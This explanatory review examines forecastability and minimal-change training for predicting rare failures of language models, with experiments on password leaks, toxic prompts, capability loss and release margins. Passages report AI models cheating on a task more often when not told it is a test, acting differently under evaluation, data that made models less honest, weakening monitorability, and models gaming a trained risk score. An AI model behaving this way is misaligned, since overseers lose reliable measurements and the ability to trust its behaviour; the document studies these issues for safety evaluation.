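The researchers developed minimal-change training instead of repeating those runs with the penalty at the right token. They tested it on toxic WildChat prompts and on the password game with the stricter system prompt. The method replaces the improving-only mask with an anchor constraint, which penalises a score for rising above its original value but lets a score that has fallen below that value recover. It also adds a spread constraint, which penalises changes in the spread of the highest scores. The KL penalty applied to the first token of the reply.

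The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B five times on each set of prompts. The total squared forecast error across all test sets and runs fell 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on WildChat. The forecast improved for every test password and for 33 of the 40 WildChat test sets. At the first token of the reply, the KL divergence was 0.025 in the password game and 0.052 on WildChat, far below the 1.35 in the original password experiment. With thinking enabled, the models answered at least 15 of 16 ordinary prompts normally in every password run, and 79 of 80 across the WildChat runs.

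The researchers trained with all four combinations of the constraints to find out what each one contributed. In the table, the forecast gain is the total squared error before training divided by the total after, with a 95% interval. The KL divergence is measured at the first generated token, and the last column shows the average fall in the worst probability.

| Training | Forecast gain | KL divergence | Fall in worst probability (orders of magnitude) |
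|---|---|---|---|
| **Password game** | | | |
| Mask | 185 (46–1,157) | 0.0057 | 44.5 |
| Anchor | 1,091 (808–1,483) | 0.0096 | 44.1 |
| Mask and spread | 0.82 (0.44–1.36) | 0.012 | 38.9 |
| Anchor and spread | 4.41 (3.52–5.63) | 0.00046 | 2.6 |
| **WildChat** | | | |
| Mask | 6.39 (3.23–19.5) | 22 | 45.9 |
| Anchor | 5.63 (2.27–16.4) | 0.015 | 7.2 |
| Mask and spread | 0.73 (0.52–1.03) | 9.7 | 28.5 |
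| Anchor and spread | 3.17 (2.27–4.42) | 0.00004 | 1.7 |

Moving the penalty to the right token was not enough. With the mask alone on WildChat, the one model the researchers sampled never opened a thinking block, and 9 of its 16 replies were degenerate. The penalty in these runs was weighted a tenth as heavily as in the collapsed runs, so a heavier penalty at the right token might have worked better, but nobody has tried that combination.

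On WildChat, the forecast gain with the anchor constraint alone was nearly as large as with the mask, and the KL divergence was about 1,400 times smaller. In the password game, the risk fell about as far as with the mask, but the KL divergence was larger.

Adding the spread constraint to the mask gave no clear forecast gain on either set of prompts, and the models still changed a lot. This is probably because the mask conflicts with the spread constraint. The mask keeps pushing scores down and blocks every rise, including those that would restore the original spread. The anchor constraint allows those rises, and only the spread and anchor constraints together gave a better forecast with a small change to the model.

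### Straightening and compression

Training can improve a tail forecast by straightening the tail, so that a line fits it better, or by compressing it, so that the high scores lie closer together. If training makes the gaps between the logarithms of the failure probabilities ten times smaller, a forecast that was wrong by two orders of magnitude will be wrong by about 0.2 orders of magnitude. The squared error falls 100-fold, although the tail is no straighter. The forecast is more accurate, but compressing the tail that much changes the model a lot.

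To separate the effect of compressing the scores from that of improving the tail's shape, Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled each trained model's scores to roughly the spread that a straightened copy of the original tail would have, then recalculated the forecast gain. With the mask alone, the 185-fold gain in the password game fell to 0.20, meaning that at equal spread the squared error was five times larger than before training. The 1,091-fold gain with the anchor constraint also fell to 0.20. Minimal-change training still had gains of 3.45 in the password game and 3.18 on WildChat, so most of its improvement came from a better shape. The researchers treat this calculation as a diagnostic because other ways of removing the effect of compression would give different numbers.

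Even a straight tail would not have allowed a much larger gain. With the spread held at that level and no prompt riskier than before, the best gain from a straight tail was 4.67 in the password game and 6.24 on WildChat. Minimal-change training achieved 74% and 51% of those figures. The limit is low because a straight tail still leaves the sampling noise, which made up about nine-tenths of the remaining error. Fitting the line to more scores raises the limit. On WildChat, it was 1.7 to 3.7 with ten scores, 4 to 9 with 50, 22 to 31 with 200, and 88 with 1,000. A developer who can use a fit set of several thousand prompts may get a much larger gain from minimal-change training than it gave in these experiments.

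Tails of other shapes could in principle do better than straight ones. A numerical search found gains of 20 to 25 in the password game and 9.4 to 12.5 on WildChat. However, the search fitted each tail to the same prompts it was tested on, and a model might not be able to learn such shapes from other prompts.

For now, developers have to choose between a large improvement in forecasts and a small change to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend the mask when lowering risk matters at least as much as forecasting it. They recommend minimal-change training for most other uses, such as when a developer has already evaluated the model in other ways and wants those results to remain valid.

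A 4.4-fold reduction in squared error is modest, because it only halves the typical error. For one test password that the researchers examined closely, the root-mean-square error fell from 5.3 orders of magnitude to 2.6. The forecast was still typically wrong by a factor of about 400, so a developer could hardly use it. For one WildChat test set, the error fell from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 0.64, leaving the forecast typically wrong by a factor of about four, which a developer could work with.

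### Averages that mislead

These gains are calculated from total errors. Most of the study's improvement factors are instead averages of each run's own ratio, which a single run can dominate. Suppose two training runs both start with a squared error of 1, and one ends at 0.001 while the other worsens to 2. Their improvement factors are 1,000 and 0.5, which average about 500, but the total error has risen slightly, from 2 to 2.001.

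Something similar happened in the collapsed WildChat runs that used direct risk minimization. Those models were useless, but their errors still show how the arithmetic can go wrong.

| Qwen3 model | Improvement factor in each run | Mean | Median | Average error before ÷ average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.49; 52.6; 2.61 | 18.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.7B | 7.01; 216; 6.11 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
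| 4B | 0.66; 48.3; 1.10 | 16.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 8B | 0.25; 138; 0.35 | 46.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

At 8 billion parameters, two of the three runs made the forecast worse, and the average squared error more than doubled, from 3.76 to 8.38. The mean improvement factor was still 46, because the third run's factor was very large. The choice of measure also changes which method looks better. The mean factors for forecastability training were 4.75, 38.9, 326 and 25.8, lower than those for direct risk minimization at three of the four model sizes. By the ratio of average errors, forecastability training was better at all four. This kind of outlier came from the same random seed at every size, so the four sizes are not independent confirmations.

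The ratio of average errors has the opposite weakness, because one run with a large remaining error can dominate it. In the password game, the anchor constraint looks about six times better than the mask by this ratio (a gain of 1,091 against 185), but it was only 2.2 times better by the geometric mean of the runs' factors, which gives less weight to extreme runs.

It helps to look at the errors themselves as well as the improvement factors. In another version of the stricter password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the fit sets from the mildest prompts and the deployment sets from the others. The mean improvement factors were 381 for forecastability training and 53 for direct risk minimization, a sevenfold difference. But the average squared error after training was 0.835 for forecastability training, only 28% lower than the 1.157 for direct risk minimization. With only a few runs, researchers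 can list the error before and after training for each one, so that readers can see whether a single run is responsible for the average.

### Tests that would measure the cost

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can reduce a model's other abilities, for example by making it a tenth worse at coding. A sample of 16 replies is too small to detect a loss like that, though it is large enough to show that a model prints asterisks.

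*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 short news-style passages and tested it on seven benchmarks. BBH, GPQA and MuSR mainly test reasoning, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The LoRA version trained only a small set of added weights, as Schwarzer and Niekum did for their language models.

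| Model | BBH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.7 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 42.9 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 52.3 | 28.4 | 40.7 | 38.3 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuned with a KL penalty | 53.4 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 52.7 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 39.9 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |

A developer who tested only BBH, GPQA and MuSR would have seen almost no loss, even though the mathematics score had halved. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning first erodes the skills the model gained in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Across the seven benchmarks, the gain from post-training and the later loss were strongly correlated in three of four models (0.83 to 0.98) and moderately in the fourth (0.56). Instruction following, mathematics and code are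 therefore the first things to test after forecastability training. The LoRA results suggest that the loss might be smaller than with full fine-tuning. The KL penalty recovered only 3 of the 25 points lost in mathematics, so it does not replace testing.

An average over benchmarks can hide a loss like this. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports both the mean decline, with any improvement counted as zero, and the largest single decline. For the fully fine-tuned model above, the mean decline is 8.2 points and the largest is 25.4.

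Gains can also offset losses within a single benchmark. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right, and corrects for lucky guesses. A score of 80% on a test with four options, for example, implies that the model answered about 73% of the questions without guessing. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea during training by adding up each prompt's gains and losses between successive saved copies of the model. The overall change doesn't show when an ability disappears and later returns. Developers should also check the format of the answers before treating a lower score as lost ability, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that small differences in format could make a model look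 worse than it was.

Some side effects have no obvious connection to the training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier cases in which examples of insecure code made a model broadly misaligned, and outdated bird names led one to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Training data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which was discovered only after release. Ye and colleagues built an automated search that found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, mostly by training Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA on about 150 examples at a time. Machine-learning researchers who read samples from 64 of the datasets identified the effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. The search was designed to find such datasets, so it doesn't show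 how common they are. But if specialists can barely predict a side effect from the training data, a developer can't safely test only the abilities that seem related to the training.

Even a small change to a model's weights can alter its outputs on inputs that training was not meant to affect. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, shows why with a simple model whose output is the weighted sum of an input's features. If training has to raise the output by 1 for the input (1, 0), the smallest change that does so adds 1 to the first weight. This also raises the output for the input (0.5, 1) by 0.5, and only inputs whose first feature is zero are unaffected. For more general models, the paper proves that the unwanted change on other inputs is at least proportional to the square of the intended change, multiplied by a measure of how much the targeted inputs and the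 other inputs depend on the same directions in the weights. The proof covers training on a few examples with a squared-error loss, and the bound weakens as the number of examples grows. Forecastability training uses thousands of prompts and a more complicated loss, so the bound does not apply directly, though the same mechanism may be present.

Test results can also depend on when a model is tested and in which language. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training on documents can create a link between two behaviours that appears only after later fine-tuning, so a developer who plans to train the model again should repeat the tests afterwards. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning often changed a model's compliance with harmful requests more in the language of the training data than in English, so testing only in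 English could miss such changes.

A fair test of forecastability training would run all these benchmarks on the original model, on models from forecastability training and on models from direct risk minimization, with several runs of each and with thinking both on and off. It would also need many questions to detect small losses. Suppose that on a benchmark of 500 questions, 25 answers change from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. The overall score stays the same, but the standard error of the change is about 1.4 percentage points, so a real loss of one point could not be distinguished from chance on that benchmark alone.

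## Checking that the model has not become less safe

A forecast can improve while the model becomes more dangerous, and the developer cannot detect this from the forecast error alone. The developer has to score the original and trained models on the same large set of held-out inputs and compare the two sets of scores.

### Failing more predictably

Training made the model riskier in the early trial that Schwarzer and Niekum ran without the improving-only mask. The table compares those runs with the masked ones. Before training, the average squared error was about 3 squared orders of magnitude in every case, and the highest leak probability on the test passwords was typically 7% to 11%.

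| Training | Runs | Steps | Split of each task set | Squared error after training | Highest leak probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 5 | 50 | Fixed | 0.33 | 55% |
| Mask | 5 | 50 | Fixed | 6.4 | 3 in a trillion |
| Mask, main experiment | 10 | 200 | New at every step | 0.070 | Below 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

A developer could take the new forecast at face value without being badly misled, because without the mask it was typically within a factor of four of the truth. But the old forecast was typically wrong by a factor of 50, so a higher forecast after training could mean either that the risk had risen or only that the forecast no longer underestimated it. Comparing the actual highest scores before and after training shows which is true.

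All these runs used the KL penalty, but it did not prevent the rise. Raising the leak probability from 11% to 55% on one prompt adds about half a unit of KL divergence on that prompt. Averaged over the 935 prompts in one password's task set, that is about 0.0005, too little for the penalty to have much effect.

The first two rows differ only in the mask, so comparing them is fair. The third row is harder to compare because the main experiment changed the splits, the number of steps, and the way the program chose which prompts to rescore during training. No run used the new recipe without the mask, so the table can't show how much the mask lowers accuracy in the main experiment. It also can't show which change fixed the masked runs, because they were all made at once.

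The fixed split is the most likely cause. Schwarzer and Niekum found that with fixed splits, training could reduce the loss by raising the scores of the particular prompts in the fit set without changing those of the deployment prompts. The loss was then orders of magnitude higher on held-out sets than on the training sets. With a new split at every step, this no longer works because the same prompt is sometimes in the fit set and sometimes in the deployment set.

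When the forecast is too low, the mask still allows training to raise it by lowering the smallest of the top ten fit scores. This spreads the ten scores further apart, so the line climbs faster. The mask acts on each score separately, but all the scores depend on the same parameters, so a training step that lowers one prompt's score can raise another's.

### Inputs that became riskier

Minimal-change training has the same limitation. Its anchor constraint penalises increases in risk only on the training sets. Schwarzer and Niekum examined two held-out sets closely, one of toxic WildChat prompts and one for a single password.

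| | WildChat set | Password set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,300 | 935 |
| Prompts that became riskier | 12 | 33 |
| Largest increase in failure probability | 1.5-fold | 156-fold |
| Highest deployment probability before training | 3.2% | 38% |
| Highest deployment probability after training | 0.043% | 0.0013% |

In the WildChat set, the score at every rank of the deployment set fell. The model was therefore safer by the strict standard that compares whole distributions of harm, although it became riskier on 12 prompts. All 40 held-out WildChat sets contained at least one prompt on which risk rose, and the largest increase was about tenfold.

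These increases did little harm. The riskiest of the 33 password prompts ended with a leak probability of 3.5 in a million, below that of the worst prompt in the trained model's deployment set. However, the counts may not be typical, because the researchers chose both sets for illustration. They picked the WildChat set for its large original error. They picked the password because, of the 35 they could have shown, its worst prompt was the least dangerous, which made it easier to plot.

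An increase in failure probability on one input matters more when that input is common or the failure is serious. The tail forecast does not show this, because it covers only the highest score. Suppose that training lowers the worst prompt's failure probability from 50% to 1%, but raises it from one in a million to one in 10,000 on each of 100,000 ordinary prompts. If each prompt is run once, the expected number of failures rises from about 0.6 to about 10. A developer should add up the failure probabilities over the whole set as well as checking the highest. In the password set, the median probability fell by a factor of about two million, so there is little reason to worry about the total.

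It also helps to list the inputs whose scores rose and sort them by their scores after fine-tuning. A 1.5-fold increase from 20% is worrying, whereas a 156-fold increase from one in a billion still leaves the score too low to worry about.

### Leaks after the first token

All these comparisons are valid only if a lower risk score means a safer model. In the password game, the score depends only on the first token of the reply. A model could learn to begin with "Sure, the password is" instead of the password, and its score would improve even though it still revealed the secret.

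Schwarzer and Niekum checked whether the model had become less safe by comparing three versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, the model after direct risk minimization, and the model after forecastability training. They used the stricter system prompt and three training runs per method, with seven test passwords in each. For each password, they took the 32 deployment prompts that were riskiest for the original model and 64 random ones, sampled four replies of up to 64 tokens to each, and searched the replies for the password, for a total of 8,064 replies per method.

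| Model | Leaks at the first token | Leaks only later in the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 218 | 170 | 388 (4.8%) |
| After direct risk minimization | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After forecastability training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 170 later leaks show that the check can detect the problem it was meant to find. They also show a weakness in the score that training did not cause, since 44% of the original model's leaks came after the only token the score covers.

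Seeing no leaks in a test doesn't rule out a small chance of leaking. If each reply leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks in n replies is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so 8,064 replies without a leak give a 95% upper bound on q of 0.037%. But the replies aren't independent, because four replies to the same prompt from the same model have a lot in common, and so do replies about the same password. The bound therefore depends heavily on what counts as a separate trial.

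| If the independent trials are | Number without a leak | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Individual replies | 8,064 | 0.037% |
| Prompts, counted once per run | 2,016 | 0.15% |
| Passwords, counted once per run | 21 | 13% |

The last row is an extreme case in which the model gives away some passwords nearly every time and never gives away the others. The first row is too optimistic. Even the middle row would mean that leaks became at least 30 times rarer, so the audit is good evidence that training did more than move the leaks to a later token.

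The audit is much weaker evidence about rare failures. The bound applies to the average over this mixture of prompts, and a single prompt could cause leaks far more often. The audit would also miss leaks after the 64th token, and a plain search for the password would miss hints and backwards spellings, which the system prompt also forbids. The prompts were chosen for their effect on the original model, and the trained model's worst prompts may be different. An attacker would optimise new prompts against the model in use.

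A model that printed only asterisks, like those whose replies collapsed on natural prompts, would pass this audit perfectly, so the developer also has to check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

The score is a less reliable measure of harm in the WildChat runs. A model with a low probability of an offensive first word can still write a reply that starts harmlessly and becomes abusive in the second sentence. A similar audit of these runs would need a judge to read whole replies, because there is no single word to search for.

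### Forecasts that training never used

In the stricter password game, training also made forecasts more accurate under five variants of the formula that were not used in training. On natural prompts, forecasts under the same variants improved in all 60 combinations of model size, run and variant, but the models in those tests had collapsed.

The password results rule out overfitting to the formula, but they are a less demanding test than they seem. Suppose training only compresses the tail, dividing the logarithm of every failure probability by ten. Every risk score then shifts by the same amount, and the forecasts from all five variants shift with them, so each variant's error in orders of magnitude falls exactly tenfold. Compression probably accounts for much of the result, since it accounted for the improvement under the mask in the minimal-change experiments. A more informative test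 would apply the unused variants to models from minimal-change training, which mostly improved the tail's shape.

### Inputs that training never used

A change in the inputs is a bigger threat than a change in the formula. In one version of the password game, the fit sets contained only the mildest family of prompts, while each deployment set held 887 prompts from three other families and four optimized ones. Schwarzer and Niekum split the training sets the same way. Forecastability training reduced the average squared error from 13.8 to 0.455, while calibration alone reduced it to 1.2. After forecastability training, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about five. The average improvement was 59-fold, almost the same as without the shift, though the remaining error was larger. Two of the ten runs broke down before the end, so the researchers used earlier copies of those models.

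These runs had to keep the splits fixed, because new splits would have mixed the families. The fixed splits did not spoil the forecasts this time, possibly because what the model learns from a fixed split by family carries over to new passwords. The model can learn to treat the mild family differently from the rest, and the fit set for a new password also comes from the mild family. If this is the reason, the forecast might be much worse for a developer who tested with a different family.

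The experiment shows that training can correct for a shift the developer knows about and has samples of. It can't show what happens when users do something nobody anticipated, because the training and test deployment sets came from the same families. In theory, a shift adds a term to the forecast error, equal to the gap between the two sources' scores at the one-in-N level. Training minimises the total error, so it can either shrink this gap or cancel it with an error in the other direction. If the shift makes a forecast two orders of magnitude too low and the shape of the tail makes it two too high, the errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right. If people's use of the model then changes and the gap grows to five orders of magnitude, the forecast will be three orders of magnitude too low.

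An unforeseen attack could also make the trained model's forecast more misleading than the original's, as it could with direct risk minimization. Suppose the original forecast is 5% and an unknown kind of attack succeeds 20% of the time. Training lowers the scores of every kind of prompt it includes, and the forecast falls to one in a billion. If the unknown attack still succeeds 20% of the time, the forecast, which was too low by a factor of four, is now too low by a factor of 200 million.

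A useful experiment would be to remove one family of prompts from training and then include it in the test deployment sets. Schwarzer and Niekum already have the prompts for this. They could, for example, remove the optimized prompts for all 33 training passwords. If the forecasts for the other seven passwords stayed accurate, that would be the best evidence so far that the method can forecast failures on kinds of prompts missing from training, though only for attacks that somebody had already thought of.

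### Models that recognise tests

A fit set can also fail to represent real use because the model recognizes it as a test. Even if the prompts are worded realistically, the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being evaluated, and the scores then measure only its behavior under evaluation.

There is some recent evidence that this happens. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

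If the same thing happened across a whole fit set, the forecast could be far too low. Going from 34% to 7% is a drop of 0.9 on the risk-score scale. If recognising the test lowered every fit score by 0.9, and the forecast were otherwise perfect, a worst prompt with a true failure probability of 1% would get a forecast of about 0.001%.

Models can also do worse in safety tests than in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's agent safety tests with similar situations in production, where agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect purposes had opposite effects. A forecast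 from such tests might overestimate failures, which is safer than underestimating them but still inaccurate.

Developers know more about how often models recognise tests than about how this recognition changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A forecaster needs an estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction, but cheema found little or no such estimate.

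Drawing new splits at every step does not solve this problem. It stops the model from telling the fit set apart from the deployment set, but both sets come from the developer's collection, and both may look like tests. The measured forecast error could then be tiny even if failures in real use followed a different tail. The password game can't reveal this effect, because every prompt in both sets is an obvious attack.

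The best precaution is to draw the fit set from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. A developer could also make the forecast several times, with and without a line identifying the prompts as a test, and with different stated purposes. If the forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, the developer has little reason to trust any of them. After release, the developer can compare the scores of real inputs with those in the fit set, rank by rank. This reveals a mismatch only at levels of rarity that both samples reach, so forecasts for the far tail still depend on assumptions.

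Monitoring the released model might catch failures that the forecast missed, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that monitoring is becoming less reliable. The pre-release tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening.

### Training on the measure

A more general objection to the whole approach is that a measure tends to become less informative when a model is trained to do well on it, because the model can improve its score without improving what the score was meant to track. Forecastability training seems especially vulnerable to this problem, since the developer will later use the same score the model was trained on to decide whether it is safe.

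Even the successful runs show signs of degradation. After training on the stricter password game, 44 of the 70 combinations of run and test password had exact ties among the top ten fit scores, at the precision the researchers used, so the score could no longer rank some of the prompts it was meant to rank. The original scores had almost no ties.

Schwarzer and Niekum accept that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure, as can any safety training against an evaluation. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements that training never used, such as the audit of whole replies. This is good advice, and it worked in the one case where they tried it. It also implies keeping the fit set out of training. Their analysis predicts that fine-tuning only on the fit-set inputs can lower the line without lowering the worst deployment score, which would make the forecast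 more reassuring but less accurate.

But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Forecasting is needed because direct tests can't detect very rare failures, and the audit is a direct test. At best it can confirm that leaks are rarer than about one in 2,700. Any claim about a one-in-a-million failure, let alone one in 10⁴⁰, still depends on the score that training has been pushing down. A larger audit would help, but showing that leaks are rarer than one in a million would take about three million independent replies without a leak. The importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues would measure rarer leaks with the same effort.

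A developer might do better to train on one risk score and make the release forecast from a second, though nobody has tried this yet. The second score could be the estimated probability of a leak anywhere in the reply, or the verdict of a judge that was not used in training. If the tail of the second score was also easier to forecast after training, that would be strong evidence that the model itself had changed in the right way.

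An audit kept out of training also stops being an independent check if the developer retrains the model until a version passes. The audit has then become part of the training, even though no gradient came from it, and the developer needs new prompts or a different check for the final version.

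## Setting a safety margin and deciding on release

A developer needs a limit and a safety margin to turn a tail forecast into a release decision. The limit is the highest failure probability the developer would accept on the worst prompt. The margin allows for the forecast's typical error. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a tenfold margin, the developer releases the model only if the forecast is 1 in 10,000 or lower. A more accurate forecast needs a smaller margin, which is the main practical benefit of forecastability training.

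### A worked example

Suppose the developer sets the margin at twice the typical (root-mean-square) forecast error. On the WildChat test set that Schwarzer and Niekum show, minimal-change training cut this error from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 0.64. The margin would therefore fall from 3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) to 1.28 (a factor of about 19). The last two rows of the table describe the one split into fit and deployment prompts that the researchers plot.

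| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Typical forecast error (orders of magnitude) | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| Safety margin | 1,000-fold | 19-fold |
| Highest acceptable forecast, for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Forecast for the worst prompt | About 1 in 2,000 | Between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 4,600 |
| Actual failure probability on the worst prompt | 1 in 31 | 1 in 2,300 |

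Without a margin, the developer would have released the original model, because its forecast of 1 in 2,000 is within the limit. Its worst prompt was about 32 times over the limit, so the margin would have prevented a bad release. But with the margin, the developer would also have held back the trained model, even though it was within the limit. The trained model's forecast was accurate to within a factor of two on this split, but the developer can't know that in advance and has to allow for a factor of 19.

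With a looser limit of 2%, training would have changed the decision. The highest acceptable forecast would have been 1 in 50,000 before training and about 1 in 950 after it. The developer would have held back the original model and released the trained one, and both decisions would have been right.

This example overstates the method's typical benefit, because the researchers chose the set for its large original error. The squared error fell 5.2-fold on this set, compared with a median of 3.3-fold over all 40 test sets. The median improvement would shrink a 1,000-fold margin to about 45-fold. A set with a good original forecast has less to gain, since the same improvement would shrink a tenfold margin to about 3.5-fold.

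The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- The errors are roughly normal and centred on zero. In that case, the true risk exceeds the forecast by more than the margin about 2% of the time. Without any assumption about their shape, up to a quarter of the errors could be larger than twice the root-mean-square error.
- The real deployment is about eight times the size of the fit set, as in this test. A longer extrapolation needs a larger margin, and nobody has measured how much larger it would be for a deployment of billions.
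- Real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test.
- The risk score measures the harm the developer cares about. Here it covers only the first word of the reply.

Each error compares the forecast with the highest score that occurred, so the errors already include the effect of luck in which prompts arrive. The developer doesn't need to add a further allowance for it.

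### Counting only the dangerous errors

A root-mean-square error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which can make the margin far too large. For the test password that Schwarzer and Niekum examined closely, minimal-change training left a typical error of 2.6 orders of magnitude, which gives a margin of about 160,000-fold. But the trained model's forecasts for that password were on average 2.2 orders of magnitude too high, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A forecast two standard deviations below the average would be too low by only about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so a fourfold margin would be enough if new passwords behaved the same way.

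It is therefore better to base the margin on the underestimates alone. A simple method is to make forecasts for several test sets that played no part in training and use the largest underestimate as the margin. With n test sets, the chance that the next set of the same kind has a larger underestimate is at most 1 in n + 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. For the seven test passwords in each of the study's runs, that limit is 1 in 8. Lowering it to 1% takes 99 test sets, each with a full deployment set of scored prompts.

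### Does training remove a margin the developer already had?

The training loss squares the forecast error, so it penalises a forecast that is two orders of magnitude too high as much as one that is two orders of magnitude too low. A developer worried about safety would much prefer the overestimate. The standard forecast is too high on average because of how it ranks the top scores, so training could remove a safety margin that the developer didn't know they had.

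Schwarzer and Niekum defend the symmetric loss, arguing that the built-in overestimate is not a reliable safety margin because its size depends on the number of fitted scores, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A developer can instead add a known margin to an accurate forecast, or base the release decision on a confidence bound.

Their calculations support the first part of this argument. They calculated the average bias on a straight tail for 49 combinations of settings, with 5 to 50 fitted scores and deployments 2 to 1,000 times the size of the fit set. The bias ranged from −0.07 s to 3.11 s, where s is the tail's steepness. A developer who fitted the line to more scores to reduce the noise could therefore lose the accidental margin.

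The accidental margin also gives little protection. With 44 fit prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the scatter is about three times the bias. If the errors are roughly normal, the forecast is too low about 37% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. That is close to the 34% Jones and colleagues measured. The bias helps even less when the fit set misses a rare kind of prompt.

The second part of the defence is harder to check. To add back the right margin, a developer has to know how often the trained model's forecasts are too low and by how much. Schwarzer and Niekum mostly report squared errors for their trained models, which don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. An error in either direction is easy to correct only if it is consistent.

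The symmetric loss can also direct training at harmless errors, such as the overestimate for one password that dominated the weakest run with the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer might accept that error, especially if removing it meant changing the model further.

The improving-only mask makes the loss less symmetric in practice, because training can correct an overestimate only by lowering scores in the fit set. The developer still loses some of the accidental margin.

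### Other ways to be cautious

A one-sided loss would build the caution into training. For example, the penalty could be 19 points for each order of magnitude of underestimate and 1 point for each order of magnitude of overestimate. If training could only shift the forecasts up or down, the loss would be lowest when 5% of them were too low. The loss still needs some penalty for overestimates, because without one, a forecast of 100% for every model would get a perfect score and block every release.

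The study did not test a one-sided loss. Training changes the model as well as the forecast, so it could reduce such a loss by spreading the top fit scores further apart, which makes the line rise faster. The margin would then be part of the model's behaviour, where it is hard to see and later fine-tuning could remove it. Keeping the margin separate seems better because the developer can see it and change it without retraining.

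With a confidence bound, the developer builds the caution into the forecast instead. If the tail is straight, the distribution of the sampling error is known in units of s, so the developer can calculate a level that the worst score will exceed only 5% of the time. Assuming roughly normal errors, this level is about 4 s above the forecast at sizes of 44 and 891. If s is 0.5, a forecast failure probability of 0.01% becomes an upper bound of 29%. The true bound would be wider because the developer has to estimate s from the same ten scores.

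Few models would pass a release test with a bound that loose, but it is appropriate given how little information ten scores provide. Using more scores from a larger fit set would tighten it. The bound accounts only for sampling noise, so it would still be too low if the tail curved upward or the fit set missed a dangerous kind of prompt.

The developer can also forecast for a larger deployment than planned. On a straight tail with a known slope, forecasting for 55 times as many prompts raises the forecast by 4 s, about as much as the confidence bound does. This method is easy to use and explain, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it doesn't guarantee an upper confidence bound. The increase depends on the slope of the fitted line. If the fit set happens to give a line that is too flat, the forecast is too low, and the increase meant to correct it is also too small.

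A margin based on past underestimates doesn't have this weakness, and it accounts for errors from curved tails and missing prompts to the extent that they occurred in the test sets. It is probably the best default for a developer with enough test sets. The confidence bound is a useful check when there are only a few test sets.

### Choosing what to do with the model

| Situation | Option | What to watch for |
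|---|---|---|
| The forecast is within the limit even after the margin | Leave the model alone | Whether the test prompts still represent real use |
| The forecast is wrong by a similar amount on every test set | Calibrate the forecast | A nearly constant forecast that can't tell safe from dangerous |
| The risk is too high, and the developer has examples of the worst prompts | Direct risk minimization | Lost abilities, refusals of harmless requests, and a forecast that may still be poor |
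| The risk is too high and the forecast errors are unpredictable | Forecastability training with the mask | Large changes in the model's replies, so the developer has to repeat every evaluation |
| The risk is probably acceptable, but the margin is too wide to confirm it | Minimal-change training | A modest gain, which may still leave the margin too wide |
| The developer has no examples of the rare prompts that matter | None of these is enough | The developer has to search for such prompts, restrict the release or wait |

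The order of the first two rows matters because calibration doesn't change the model, so all its earlier evaluations remain valid. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it changes the release decision. If direct risk minimization has already lowered the worst risk far below the limit, a more accurate forecast is unlikely to change that decision.

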